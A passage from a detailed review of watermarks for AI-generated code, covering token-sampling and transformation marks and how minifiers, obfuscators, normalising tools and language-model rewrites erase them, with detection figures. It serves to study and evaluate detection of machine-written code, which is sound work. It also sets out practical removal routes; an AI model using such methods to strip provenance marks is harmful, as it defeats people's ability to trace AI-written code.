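| SWEET | 867 | 827 | 95.39% |
| SynthID-Text | 53 | 52 | 98.11% |
| All | 1,620 | 1,557 | 96.11% |

At the 5% significance level used, the test would reject about 5% of sets by chance even if the assumption were exactly true, so the remaining 3.89% are not evidence against it.

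Passing the test doesn't prove that a particular set has no leftover signal, because 30 scores are too few to reveal a small one. But a signal common to most sets would have raised the total number of rejections. If the scores in every set had averaged 0.3 standard deviations too high, the test would have rejected about a third of the sets. The evidence is therefore good for the green-list method and SWEET, at least for short Python programs, but weaker for SynthID-Text, which has only 53 sets.

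### Comparing against real code

The main experiment compared marked programs with a theoretical normal curve instead of real unmarked code. This could mislead because real code repeats many tokens. Zhang, Li and colleagues recalculated the Python results for the green-list method against four kinds of real code: unmarked output from the same models, human-written solutions, and unmarked code run through each of the two Python tools. In all four comparisons, the average AUROC was 0.80 to 0.81 before obfuscation and about 0.52 afterwards.

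Marked and unmarked files scored almost the same after minification. Adjusting a detector's threshold to match the normal scores of unmarked minified files would therefore do little to help a company tell them apart.

### Shorter runs, stronger marks and longer code

Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommended basing the green list on only two or three preceding tokens so that the mark would survive more edits. Zhang, Li and colleagues tested the method with one to four preceding tokens on JavaScript from Llama. The average AUROC was between 0.81 and 0.82 at every length before obfuscation, and no result exceeded 0.6 after JS Obfuscator. Using fewer tokens helps when edits are scattered, but an obfuscator leaves too few places where even two neighbouring tokens survive. Zhang, Li and colleagues did not test Unigram, but it had done worse than the green-list method under Suresh and colleagues'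 simple edits.

A stronger signal didn't protect the mark either. Zhang, Li and colleagues built a deliberately unrealistic mark to test how much signal strength matters. They had a model write 500 answers to each JavaScript problem, discarded those that failed the tests, and kept the answer with the largest share of secretly chosen runs of five tokens. Generating 500 answers per request would be impractical for any real product, and few users supply a complete set of tests with their request. The mark had an AUROC of 0.975, and 158 of the 164 problems had a correct answer. UglifyJS reduced the AUROC to 0.509. At a threshold that should wrongly flag 5% of unmarked programs, the detector caught 88% of the marked programs before obfuscation and 7.6% after it.

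The revision also tests ACW, a newer mark for code that Guo and Cheng (2025) describe in *Practical and Effective Code Watermarking for Large Language Models*. ACW analyses a program's syntax tree, a diagram of how its parts fit together, to find components that the model can replace without changing what the code does. It then favours certain tokens at those places. Using the syntax tree improves detection and protects the code from errors, but it didn't make the mark robust. Zhang, Li and colleagues generated 3,280 marked answers to the HumanEval problems, and the AUROC was 0.529 after they ran the answers through Python-Minifier.

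One experiment tested whether marks survive better in longer code, using 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real problems in large software projects. An AI agent running on the model Qwen3.5-35B-A3B solved 44% of them when its code was not watermarked. The detector examined only the lines the agent added.

The green-list method worked poorly here even before obfuscation. The two settings with the highest AUROCs, 0.774 and 0.750, reduced the share of solved tasks to 16% and 26%. Seven of the 15 settings kept more than 80% of the original success rate, but their average AUROC was only 0.612. Python-Minifier lowered that average to 0.491, taking 0.23 seconds per patch on one processor core. The exact figures are uncertain with 50 tasks, but there was no sign in this test that larger projects protect the mark. However, the mark was weaker to begin with than in the short problems,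 so obfuscation had less to remove.

### Readability and hidden errors

Obfuscated code is easy to recognise, which limits who would want to use the attack. A teacher will be suspicious of homework in which every variable has a one-letter name, even without a detector. But minified JavaScript is normal on the web and doesn't indicate who wrote it. In both cases the reader may know that someone ran a tool, but can no longer use the mark to tell whether an AI model wrote the original.

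Obfuscated code is also hard to maintain, and Zhang, Li and colleagues accept that passing tests doesn't measure readability, maintainability or efficiency. They argue that correct behaviour is the most basic requirement and sometimes the only one, as in programming competitions, software distributed in obfuscated form, and online services whose customers don't see the code.

This answers the objection for those uses but not for a team that has to fix bugs in the code next year. For that team, the results for renaming and refactoring, where part of the mark often survived, are more relevant. A smaller experiment in *Disappearing Ink* suggests that the mark can disappear without leaving the code minified. GPT-4o wrote new versions of the 158 programs with the unrealistically strong mark, and UglifyJS would reduce each new version to the same minified form as its original. In 98.1% of the sets,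 the scores of the new versions fitted the curve for unmarked code. Nobody rated how readable these versions were, and the method used a language model as well as an obfuscator.

Tests can also miss changes in behaviour. Some tests happened to expose the tuple bug in PyMinifier, but similar errors may have gone unnoticed in other programs. These errors are faults in particular tools, though, and don't help the detector. Python-Minifier caused no test failures and removed at least as much of the signal as PyMinifier.

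### Marks that do not use N-grams

Zhang, Li and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem applies only to N-gram marks. They defend this focus by pointing out that these marks are common in research and companies already use them. Their theory also indicates that a more durable mark would have to depend on something the attacker's rewrites leave unchanged. Every program in a set would then carry the mark, and distribution consistency would fail.

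They sketch one such mark, which uses calls to outside libraries. For example, the Python library pandas has two names for the function that finds missing values, `isna` and `isnull`. A secret key and the preceding library calls would decide which name the model should prefer. Ordinary obfuscators rename a program's own variables but leave library functions alone, so the sequence of choices would survive.

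The idea exists only as pseudocode and would need a lot of suitable code. If half of the options are green at each call and the model always picks a green one, the detector needs 16 scored calls to reach a z-score of 4. `count_over` makes no library calls, and most library functions have no exact equivalent. Zhang, Li and colleagues argue that an attacker would need detailed knowledge of each library to replace its functions safely. That is true of complicated substitutions, but an attacker could quite easily add pairs such as `isna` and `isnull` to an obfuscator, because official documentation lists them.

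Transformation marks, such as the one by Choi and colleagues, also fall outside the theorem. Zhang, Li and colleagues expect obfuscators to disrupt these marks too, because a tool can reverse the rewrites that store them. They did not test this, and they note that disruption depends on whether the obfuscator includes those rewrites.

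## Marks that are themselves code transformations

Transformation marks store information in the choice between equivalent forms of code, so they don't depend on any run of tokens staying intact. But the owner adds these marks by rewriting code without changing what it does, and anyone else can remove them the same way.

Since 2023, researchers have published several marks of this kind and protected them with repetition, error correction, secret rules or a stored copy of the original. These defences help against scattered edits, but none of the robustness tests described below used a tool that resets every choice a mark depends on.

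### Three bits in `count_over`

The function offers at least three choices that don't affect its result, and each can store one bit. In Python, `int()` returns 0.

| Bit | Form for 0 | Form for 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First | `total = 0` | `total = int()` |
| Second | `value > limit` | `limit < value` |
| Third | `total = total + 1` | `total += 1` |

The original function already reads as 001. This version stores 110:

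```python
def count_over(values, limit):
    # count the readings above the limit
    total = int()
    for value in values:
        if limit < value:
            total = total + 1
    return total
```

If an attacker chooses each form in the function at random, each bit has a one in two chance of surviving. Bit accuracy therefore falls to 50% on average, and all three bits survive only one time in eight. The attacker needs to know which choices exist, but a secret key that decides which place holds which bit does not prevent the attack. Swapping every form for its alternative would be less effective, because every bit would then be wrong and the owner could recover the mark by flipping them all.

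Normalisation has the same effect without randomness. A tool that always writes `total = 0`, `value > limit` and `total = total + 1` turns all eight possible marked versions into the same text, so no detector can tell them apart, even with the key. The person running the tool doesn't have to know that the function contains a mark. A normaliser can also do far less than Barak and colleagues' ideal obfuscator, since it only has to cover the choices that the mark uses.

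### What repetition buys

A longer program has room to store each bit several times, and the reader can then take a majority vote. With five copies, the vote goes wrong only if at least three copies are wrong:

```
P(wrong) = 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵
```

Here p is the chance that an edit has changed any one copy.

| Error per copy | Majority of five wrong | All three bits right |
|---|---|---|
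| 10% | 0.9% | 97% |
| 20% | 5.8% | 84% |
| 30% | 16% | 59% |
| 40% | 32% | 32% |
| 50% | 50% | 12.5% |

Repeating each stored bit is very effective against a developer who happens to change one form in ten. But if each form has a 50% chance of being changed, repetition doesn't help, however many copies are stored. More efficient error-correcting codes have the same limit, because the final forms no longer depend on the stored bits.

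The table also assumes that errors affect the copies independently, but a refactoring tool usually changes all choices of the same kind together. If all five copies of a bit are stored in choices between `+=` and its longer form, one rule resets all five. Designers therefore spread the copies over different kinds of choice, so that an attacker has to cover several kinds.

### CodeMark: marking a training dataset

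One of these systems doesn't try to identify individual pieces of code. Sun, Du and colleagues (2023), in *CodeMark*, wanted the owner of a code collection to be able to show that someone had trained a code-completion model on it. (The variable-name mark from *Towards Tracing Code Provenance with Code Watermarking* is a different system with the same name.)

CodeMark makes two unusual forms appear together more often than they naturally would. One pair is `x = list()`, equivalent to `x = []`, followed a line or more later by `range(0, n)`, equivalent to `range(n)`. Sun and colleagues embedded this pair 4,083 times in a dataset of 412,178 Python functions. To test a suspect model, the dataset's owner gives it the beginnings of many functions, once with `list()` and once with `[]`, and counts how often it continues with `range(0, n)`. A model trained on the marked data should do so more often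 after `list()`. The owner checks the difference with a t-test, which estimates how easily chance could have produced it.

The test worked on two small models, GPT-2 and CodeT5. It detected the mark in every marked model, with p-values of 0.0021 or less, and in none of the unmarked ones, with p-values of at least 0.71. Readers also rarely noticed the mark. By the final round of a study with 22 programmers, the participants knew how the method worked. In that round, they flagged 16% of the CodeMark snippets as suspicious, compared with 11% of the unmarked snippets and 71% of those that an older method had marked with dead code.

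To test robustness, Sun and colleagues diluted the marked dataset with unmarked code, and most marks survived when the marked share was 20%. Two automated methods for finding and deleting the marked samples failed. Both worked without knowledge of the marking rules, and they kept or deleted whole samples without changing the code inside them. Someone who normalised the dataset before training would leave no `list()` or `range(0, n)` for the model to learn from. They could do this without finding the marked samples, however well hidden the mark was.

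### SrcMarker: learned choices of names and forms

SrcMarker hides four bits in each function by choosing between equivalent ways to write the same code. *Towards Code Watermarking with Dual-Channel Transformations* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2023) lists ten kinds of choice for C, C++, Java and JavaScript, including `for` or `while` loops, `if` or `switch`, and four ways to add one to a variable. In theory, these choices give 4,096 combinations, but the average function in the paper's main Java dataset allows only about 18, barely more than the 16 needed for four bits. SrcMarker therefore also replaces variable names.

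Embedding and reading work as follows:

1. One neural network turns the function into a list of numbers, and another does the same for the four bits.
2. A third network uses both lists to choose a new variable name and a feasible combination of forms.
3. An ordinary rule-based tool makes the changes, so the network itself cannot introduce a syntax error.
4. To read the mark, a decoder network estimates the four bits from the rewritten function.

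Yang and colleagues trained SrcMarker's networks together, so what each choice of transformation encodes depends on the rest of the function rather than on a fixed table. On Java, SrcMarker recovered 97% of the embedded bits when the marked code had not been altered.

| Change | Bit accuracy, Java | Bit accuracy, JavaScript |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.3% | 96.3% |
| One random transformation | 83.5% | 80.0% |
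| Up to three random transformations | 75.1% | 67.2% |
| Half of the variables renamed | 79.9% | 82.0% |
| All variables renamed | 62.7% | 64.1% |
| Half renamed and up to two transformations | 67.8% | 67.3% |

If bit errors were independent, a bit accuracy of 75.1% would mean recovering the full four-bit message about one time in three, and 62.7% about one time in six or seven. Most of the mark is in the names. A version that used only the ten kinds of form, without names, had a bit accuracy of 74% on untouched Java and 46% after two transformations, which is no better than guessing.

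An owner can combine bits from many functions in the same project to verify the mark. At 75% bit accuracy, the owner needs about 22 bits, or six functions, for a 50% probability of getting a match that would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. At 63%, the owner needs about 21 functions. In a test on 213 Java projects, Yang and colleagues could usually verify the mark in projects of moderate size even after strong attacks, and they wrongly verified 0.94% of unmarked projects. But if an attacker reduces bit accuracy to 50%, the mark is unreadable regardless of the project's size.

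In the tests in the table, the attacker knew only that names and forms carried a mark. In other tests, the attacker knew everything about the design, the rules and the training data, but did not have the owner's trained networks. This attacker trained a copy of SrcMarker, then trained a network to undo its marks. Bit accuracy on a Java benchmark fell to 72%, but only 5% of the rewritten programs still passed their tests. Using the copy to add a second mark did about as much damage to the original mark, and 98% of the programs still worked. When the attacker had the owner's networks, undoing the mark reduced accuracy to about 51%.

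The 5% figure makes removal look more destructive than it has to be. The attacking network wrote the code token by token and often broke the syntax. A rule-based tool that set all ten choices to a standard form would avoid that problem. This is feasible, since more than 99.8% of the programs changed by SrcMarker's own transformation tool still passed their tests. Yang and colleagues didn't run such a tool as an attack. They argue that anyone with a model powerful enough to produce working unmarked code could have it write the program, but a rule-based tool doesn't need a model.

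### ACW: transformations that change nothing the second time

*Efficient and Universal Watermarking for LLM-Generated Code Detection* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2024) describes ACW, a mark added by rewriting finished Python code. It needs no access to the model that wrote the code. Guo and Cheng's mark of the same name, which *Disappearing Ink* tested against Python-Minifier, is unrelated.

It uses 46 idempotent rules, so applying a rule twice gives the same result as applying it once. One rule computes a hash (a fixed number calculated from the text) for each side of a comparison and puts the side with the larger hash first. For example, if `limit` has a larger hash than `value`, the rule rewrites `value > limit` as `limit < value`, and applying it again changes nothing.

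The detector applies each relevant rule to the suspect code and flags the code as marked if nothing changes, because applying a rule a second time has no effect. Unmarked code can satisfy a rule by accident. If each rule had an independent 50% chance of that, six rules would give a false positive 1.6% of the time.

The detector rejects the code if even one rule changes something. If an edit leaves each of ten rules satisfied with 95% probability, all ten remain satisfied only 60% of the time. A majority vote would tolerate those errors. Renaming is a particular problem because a new name has a new hash. Renaming `limit` to `cutoff` gives the comparison about an even chance of being the wrong way round.

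The first version of *Resilient Watermarking for LLM-Generated Codes* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) stated that common refactoring could not easily remove the mark. The later version tests this with Ruff, a tool that finds and fixes style problems in Python code. With 369 of Ruff's rules switched on, overall accuracy stayed above 95% in all nine datasets. The test left the human-written half of each dataset unchanged, so the detection rate for marked programs fell by twice as much as overall accuracy. In the worst case, that rate fell from 94.5% to 91.5%, which is still a small loss.

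Ruff is a general tool that can be used without knowing ACW's rules. It is the only formatter in any of the five systems' tests, but it was probably an easy test for ACW. Some of ACW's rules come from formatting and refactoring tools, so Ruff and ACW often change code towards the same form. When Li and colleagues ran Ruff on the human-written programs instead, their accuracy figures imply that it made a few of them look marked, raising false positives on the HumanEval problems from 0 to about 3%.

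Choi and colleagues got a very different result. Their version of ACW detected nearly all marked files before any changes, but none after they either renamed two variables or changed the forms of any one of eight kinds of construct. They describe ACW as 45 rules from a single refactoring tool, whereas Li and colleagues describe 46 from several sources, so the two groups may not have tested quite the same system. But both versions reject a file after a single mismatch, and Choi and colleagues' edits changed code away from the forms the rules produce.

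Short functions are also a problem. According to *MATRIX* (2026), ACW needs at least four usable transformations in a snippet, and short code from language models often has fewer. MATRIX, which combines names and transformations with error-correcting codes, could mark about twice as many programs as ACW on two sets of short problems and six times as many on a third.

### CLASP: comparison with a stored original

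*CLASP* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026) uses a language model to add and read the mark. Each bit has its own class of transformations. In the four-bit version, the classes are names, loops, arithmetic and the organisation of the code. For a 1, GPT-4o applies a suitable rule from the bit's class, and for a 0 it leaves that aspect of the code unchanged. To store 1001 in `count_over`, it could rename `total` to `totalVal` and insert a blank line.

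Some of the rules preserve behaviour only in certain cases. One turns `a / b` into `a * (1 / b)`. With Java integers, this changes the result of 6 / 3 from 2 to 0, because 1 / 3 rounds down to 0. GPT-4o has to apply such rules only where they are safe, and it mostly did, as over 99% of the marked programs passed their tests.

To read the mark, the owner searches a collection of unmarked originals for the closest match. GPT-4o then compares the two versions to identify the kinds of change the embedder made. This method needs the original, because bit accuracy on the Java benchmark was 52% without it.

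The table shows Xu, Chen and colleagues' results for CLASP and SrcMarker on that benchmark.

| Change | SrcMarker | CLASP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 99.7% |
| Up to three random transformations | 78.6% | 84.5% |
| All variables renamed | 56.6% | 82.3% |
| Rewritten by GPT-4o | 50.1% | 76.9% |

After GPT-4o's rewriting, CLASP's bit accuracy was 79.0% for JavaScript, 79.7% for Python and 83.5% for C++. SrcMarker's was at chance in all three languages it supports in this comparison. The random edits were supposed to preserve behaviour but broke many programs. Only 82% of CLASP's Java programs still passed their tests after three such edits, compared with 99% after GPT-4o's rewriting. GPT-4o also removed more of the mark than the random edits did.

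A per-bit accuracy of 77% to 83% is well above chance, but if errors were independent, the decoder would recover the full four-bit message only 35% to 49% of the time. The main results also don't show how often unmarked code rewritten by GPT-4o would appear to contain a particular mark.

Neither attacker knew CLASP's rules. The complete rule set is meant to stay private, and the GPT-4o attacker knew only that a language model had added a mark. The tests also don't include a formatter, although several of the rules change only spacing, blank lines or braces. In the `count_over` example, the last bit depends on a single blank line.

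CLASP's need for the original code matters more for AI-generated code than for the ownership disputes it was designed for, because an AI company would have to store and search every unmarked answer its model had written. In the Java test, the search found the right original every time, but the benchmark had fewer than a thousand functions. A close match in the company's records would already be good evidence that its model wrote the code, even before anyone read the mark. The mark would be more useful for telling apart several copies of the same answer, for example to find out which customer leaked it.

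### Votes and error correction

The scheme by Choi and colleagues carries a much longer message, 24 bits, in naming styles and pairs of equivalent forms. Its detector needs no stored original. Votes and check bits protect the message:

1. The embedder writes the identifier with six bits for each character and adds between 8 and 32 check bits.
2. It normalises the program and lists every variable and every place where one of eight pairs of equivalent forms occurs. This gives the embedder and the detector the same list in the same order.
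3. The key assigns the places to the message and check bits. In a long file, each bit gets several votes.
4. The detector counts the votes for each bit. It treats a tie as a missing bit, and the check bits are used to fill it in.

A typical medium-sized file has 64 votes for 32 bits, or two each. If someone changes three forms, three of the bits will probably have one vote for 0 and one for 1. The detector can identify these ties, treat the three bits as missing, and work them out from the rest.

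The paper's theory uses Reed–Solomon coding, which also protects the data in QR codes. It works a little like drawing a line. Two points determine a straight line, so if someone stores four points on it, any two are enough to redraw it. Reed–Solomon codes do this with curves. Here the message consists of six symbols of four bits each, and the code adds 2t more. It can recover the message if

```
missing symbols + 2 × wrong symbols  ≤  2t
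```

Correcting a wrong symbol takes twice as much redundancy as restoring a missing one because the decoder also has to find the wrong symbol. With t = 2, the code can restore four missing symbols or correct two wrong ones.

The paper's guarantee can't be right at t = 8. The message would have 22 symbols, but the construction repeats after 15, so losing just two symbols in matching positions could make the message unreadable. This doesn't affect the main experiments, which use a shorter code with randomly generated check bits. That code fits into smaller files and usually restores a few missing bits, but isn't guaranteed to.

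Choi and colleagues tested 1,750 Python files with 17 types of attack. Five groups of 250 contained human-written solutions to programming problems, sorted by how many bits they could hold, and the other two contained code generated by GPT-4.1 and Llama-4. The detector read every identifier correctly in files that had not been attacked and raised no false alarms. The table shows how often it recovered all 24 bits from human-written files after some of the attacks.

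| Change | Short files, 8 check bits | Medium files, 8 check bits | Medium files, 32 check bits | Longest files, 8 check bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in lines | 42 | 94 | 94 | 463 |
| 8 variables renamed | 1.6% | 59.6% | 97.6% | 99.6% |
| 16 variables renamed | 0% | 29.0% | 16.2% | 100% |
| All comparison directions changed | 76.0% | 95.2% | 59.8% | 98.8% |
| All operand orders changed | 41.6% | 70.4% | 29.9% | 81.6% |
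| 10% of places flipped | 9.8% | 44.8% | Not reported | 94.1% |
| 20% of places flipped | 0% | 3.2% | Not reported | 58.0% |

The paper's abstract highlights 97.6% recovery after eight renames and 94.1% after random changes to 10% of the places. The first figure is for medium-sized files with the most check bits, and the second is for the longest files. In short files, 1.6% of the marks were still readable after eight renames, and 9.8% after the random changes.

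Extra check bits help the mark survive renaming but can make other changes more damaging. A medium-sized file has about 66 votes, so each bit gets about two votes with 32 bits but only slightly more than one with 56. With fewer votes per bit, a correct vote is less likely to cancel the wrong vote from a changed form.

Results for code written by models were in between. With 8 check bits, 58.8% of marks in GPT-4.1's files and 24.4% of those in Llama-4's survived eight renames. Llama-4's programs were about half as long, at 59 lines on average, so they had fewer votes for each bit.

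These attackers knew the method and the kinds of choice it uses, but not the key, which is a more demanding assumption than in CLASP's tests. But Choi and colleagues changed only one of the eight kinds of form at a time and never combined these changes with renaming. They calculate how many places an attacker must change to defeat the vote, but that number matters more to a person editing by hand than to someone using a tool that changes every place in one pass.

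Such a tool would repeat the embedder's first step, which normalises all the names and forms before writing the mark and doesn't need the key. In Choi and colleagues' encoding, every standard form stands for 0, and six zeros stand for the letter "a". A fully normalised file should therefore read as "aaaa", whatever identifier it contained before. The check bits wouldn't detect the change, since all zeros is a valid message in this code.

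One of the eight pairs can also change what a program does. Swapping `a + b` for `b + a` is harmless for numbers, but Python also uses `+` to join text, where the order matters. In medium-sized files, this pair provides 37% of the places that don't involve names. Choi and colleagues checked that all the marked files still parsed, but finding such an error would have required running the programs' tests.

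Even with the strongest error correction, none of the marks survived rewriting by GPT-4.1, and at most 1.6% survived rewriting by three other capable language models. GPT-3.5-turbo left 32.8% readable because it often kept some of the old names or structure.

The two papers count success differently, so this result can't be compared directly with CLASP's apparently much better one against GPT-4o. CLASP's 77% is the share of individual bits recovered correctly, whereas Choi and colleagues require the whole identifier to be correct. If errors were independent and there were no error correction, 77% accuracy per bit would recover a full 24-bit message only about 0.2% of the time. CLASP also compares the code with the original, which Choi and colleagues' detector doesn't use.

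### Ordinary tools already cover some of the choices

Many everyday tools reset some of the choices in these systems, but no single tool resets all the choices in any one of them. Formatters standardise spacing and blank lines, which carry part of the mark in both CLASP and ACW. Choi and colleagues' eight pairs include `is None` and `== None`. Python's official style guide recommends the first, so a routine clean-up may replace the second. Minifiers give local variables one-letter names, so a detector can't read a naming style from them. In Choi and colleagues' medium-sized files, names provide about two thirds of the votes.

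Normalised code also stays readable, unlike minified or obfuscated code. A team could still maintain `count_over` after a tool had standardised its three choices, and a teacher would see nothing odd about it. The practical objections to using obfuscation to remove token-sampling marks therefore mostly don't apply to normalisation.

Writing a safe normaliser takes care because the tool must recognise when two forms are equivalent, but the designer of the mark has to solve the same problem. A rule that can safely switch between `value > limit` and `limit < value` to store a bit can just as safely write every comparison in the same direction.

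Keeping the rules secret gives only limited protection against attackers. *CodeGenGuard* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), which uses similar transformations to mark a code-writing model, warns that an attacker could list all the common ones and reverse them. Rarer choices are harder to anticipate, but few programs contain them. For example, the Python library NumPy has more than 1,000 places where a programmer can either spell out a default setting or leave it out, but only 34 of these patterns occur in more than 0.1% of the functions in a large Python dataset.

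Yang, Ma and colleagues avoid this problem by adding dead code containing the rare forms to their training data. This suits a mark in a model, because someone who has only the model can't edit its training data. But a user could delete dead code from a released snippet, as ProGuard did with many of SandMark's marks. Without dead code, the mark has to use choices already in the snippet, which are mostly the common ones that an attacker would list first.

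## Marks trained to survive rewriting by another AI model

A normaliser resets only the choices its author has listed, but a language model asked to rewrite a program can rename the variables, rearrange the code and switch to a different algorithm at once, without such a list. Some designers now train their marks to survive this. RoCoMark, which was trained on such rewrites, kept roughly half of its advantage over guessing when other models rewrote the marked code.

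### What a model's rewrite looks like

A language model might turn `count_over` into this:

```python
from bisect import bisect_right

def count_over(values, limit):
    """Return how many values lie above the limit."""
    ordered = sorted(values)
    return len(ordered) - bisect_right(ordered, limit)
```

This version sorts the numbers, finds how many are at or below the limit, and subtracts that from the total. Swapping one construct for another would never turn the loop into this version. Only five of the original's 23 four-token sequences remain, all in the line that names the function. Unlike minified code, this version is easy to read and maintain.

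The new version also contains a bug. Programs often record a missing reading as NaN ("not a number"). Given the list 3, NaN, 1 and a limit of 2, the original returns 1 but the new version returns 0, because NaN prevents the list from being sorted correctly. Tests without missing readings would not reveal this bug.

Such errors are common. In *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings*, Dristi and Dwyer (2026) had six models simplify or speed up short Python programs, then ran each original and its rewrite on 1,000 to 2,000 generated inputs. Depending on the model, 19% to 35% of the rewrites gave a different answer from the original on at least one input. The programs' own tests missed about a fifth of these faulty rewrites, so roughly 7% of the rewrites that passed the tests were still wrong.

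GPT-4o did best in that study, at 19%. Stronger models also make mistakes, at least on harder tasks. In *FrontierRefactor*, Wang, Meng and colleagues (2026) asked current coding agents to make existing software faster without changing what it does. When the agents stayed in the same programming language, 86.5% of their attempts passed every functional check. An attacker with good tests can discard failed rewrites and try again, so these errors mostly hurt attackers who cannot check the result.

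Choi and colleagues prove that if a rewrite depends only on what the program does, a mark that leaves behaviour unchanged cannot be read from the rewritten code any better than by guessing. This resembles the argument about ideal obfuscators, with a language model in place of the obfuscator. Real models, however, take the code itself as input and copy parts of it. A mark can survive only in what they copy, so training a mark to survive rewriting means finding out which features models tend to keep.

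They suggest adding a token-sampling mark as a second layer. But the rewriting model samples its own tokens, so it doesn't reproduce the first model's mark. If the rewriting model marks its output, that mark identifies the rewriting model.

### SynMark: keeping the detector in step

Token-sampling marks that carry a message usually split it into blocks. The preceding tokens determine which block the next token encodes, so renaming may cause the detector to assign tokens to the wrong blocks. Instead of the preceding tokens, SynMark uses a "semantic coordinate", which should be the same at matching points in equivalent programs.

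Xu and colleagues trained a small network to produce these coordinates, using 320 short Python programs and transformed copies of them. For an eight-bit message, the network has only four possible outputs, or states. Each coordinate therefore places a position in one of four broad groups and carries little information about what the program means.

To embed the message:

1. Split the eight bits into four blocks of two, so that each block has a value from 0 to 3.
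2. Before each new token, feed all the code so far into the network to get a state. The secret key assigns each state to a block.
3. Use the key and the state to divide the vocabulary into four groups, in two different ways. To encode the value 2, favour every token that is outside group 2 in both divisions. This is about 56% of the vocabulary.
4. Add 4 to the scores of the favoured tokens. If the model's first choice is a keyword, operator or piece of spacing outside the favoured set, and the best favoured token is 2 to 4 points behind, add slightly less so that the first choice stays on top.

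To read it:

1. Run the network over the suspect code to recover the state, and so the block, at each position.
2. Check which of the four values each token supports.
3. Use a second network, Traced, to correct these scores and give each token a weight between 0 and 2 according to how reliable it seems.
4. Add up the weighted scores in each block and choose the value with the highest total.

Xu and colleagues tested SynMark on HumanEval with three models. The renaming figure for OpenCoder is an average over several renaming rates, while the figures for the other two models are for code with every name replaced.

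| Model | Bit accuracy, untouched | Bit accuracy, renamed | Pass@1 without mark | Pass@1 with mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCoder-1.5B | 80.3% | 77.6% | 40.2% | 37.0% |
| CodeLlama-7B | 88.5% | 82.3% | 22.0% | 19.7% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 87.0% | 83.8% | 34.8% | 27.0% |

SynMark did much less harm to the code than the four other multi-bit marks tested, which cut CodeLlama's Pass@1 from 22.0% to between 2.4% and 8.5%. Inserting dead code or comments had little effect on SynMark, leaving its bit accuracy on OpenCoder just below 80%, but structural rewrites lowered it to 64.2%. At that accuracy, the detector would recover a full eight-bit message only about 3% of the time if errors were independent.

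The semantic coordinates may not be the reason the marks survive renaming. When Xu and colleagues tested OpenCoder without Traced, bit accuracy after renaming was 67.5% with either the coordinates or ordinary routing by preceding tokens. Adding Traced raised it to 77.6%. The version with coordinates also used the gentler treatment of syntax, which may have hidden some of the coordinates' benefit. The coordinates did seem to help against structural rewrites, where accuracy without Traced rose from 55.1% to 60.3%.

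Xu and colleagues drew all their attacks from the families of transformation they used in training, and left rewriting by a language model out of scope. SynMark's design gives little reason to expect its mark to survive such rewriting. The detector uses a stable coordinate to identify which block a token belongs to, but the signal is in the token itself, and a model that replaces the token does so without the key.

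There is no false-positive rate either, because the detector returns eight bits for any code it reads. If a company accepted only an exact match with its own identifier, unmarked code would match about once in 256 tries, assuming all messages were equally likely.

### RoSeMary and RoCoMark: learning what rewriting leaves alone

RoSeMary and RoCoMark are transformation marks. Like SrcMarker, both hide four bits in a finished function by choosing its names and constructs, but they replace SrcMarker's small networks with CodeT5, a model pretrained on millions of code samples.

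*Robust Zero Knowledge Verifiable Watermarking of Code LLMs with ML/Crypto Co-Design* (Zhang, Javidnia and colleagues, 2025) presents RoSeMary, a watermarking system trained on random variations of its own transformations. It also includes a cryptographic proof that lets an owner show during a dispute that a mark matches without revealing the message. The proof doesn't make the mark harder to remove.

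Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *RoCoMark* that training on such variations is the weak point, because the variations look nothing like the changes a language model makes to a program. They therefore trained RoCoMark on real rewrites. It embeds a message much as SrcMarker does, using CodeT5 to turn the function into a list of numbers.

CodeT5 processes the suspect code, and a small decoder gives the probability that each bit of the message is 1. The detector reports a mark only if all four bits match the owner's message.

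Training had three stages. In the first, RoCoMark learned to write and read marks using only rule-based changes. For the second, the model MiMo-V2.5-Pro rewrote 25,000 marked Python functions using four different prompts. Training then adjusted CodeT5 so that a marked function and its rewrite produced similar numbers, while unrelated functions produced different ones. A frozen copy of CodeT5 served as a reference to keep the numbers from drifting too far for the decoder to read.

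The third stage retrained the whole system, rewarding it when rewritten marked code scored clearly higher than the unmarked original. Between rounds, a language model analysed which prompts had damaged the mark most and wrote stronger prompts.

The training functions had no tests, so the RoCoMark team could not check whether the rewrites worked. Instead, they discarded the roughly 18% of rewrites that shared too little text with the marked code. Many of these were probably broken, but the filter could also remove a correct rewrite that used a new algorithm. Keeping the discarded rewrites weakened the mark, lowering its AUROC after rewriting from 0.741 to 0.700.

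### How much survives

Another approach is to train the model that writes the code. In *SWaRL*, Javidnia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rewarded a small Qwen model for passing tests and for writing code that a detector trained alongside it could recognise. The model's Pass@1 on HumanEval rose from 55.2% to 58.2%, probably because of the reward for passing tests.

The table shows AUROC before and after rewriting. The green-list result comes from the SWaRL tests.

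| Mark | Test programs | Rewriting model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoCoMark | MBPP, Python | MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 0.974 | 0.741 |
| RoSeMary | MBPP, Python | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 0.97 | 0.73 |
| RoSeMary | C++ version of MBPP | DeepSeek-Coder-7B | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| RoSeMary | Java version of MBPP | DeepSeek-Coder-7B | 0.96 | 0.64 |
| SWaRL | MBPP, Python | Qwen2.5-3B | 0.904 | 0.819 |
| Green list | MBPP, Python | Qwen2.5-3B | 0.890 | 0.738 |

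SWaRL seems to do best, but it was tested against a weak attacker. The green-list mark also kept much of its signal in that test, although minifiers reduced its detection to chance in *Disappearing Ink*, so the small Qwen model probably left much of the code unchanged.

RoCoMark had the hardest test, in which five models rewrote the marked code: GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GLM-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and MiMo-V2.5-Pro, the only one used in training. Average AUROC was 0.742 and average bit accuracy was 75.3%, so the mark carries over to models it was not trained on. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash damaged it most. The prompts were a weaker test than the models, since the paper lists only four and the training rewrites used all of them.

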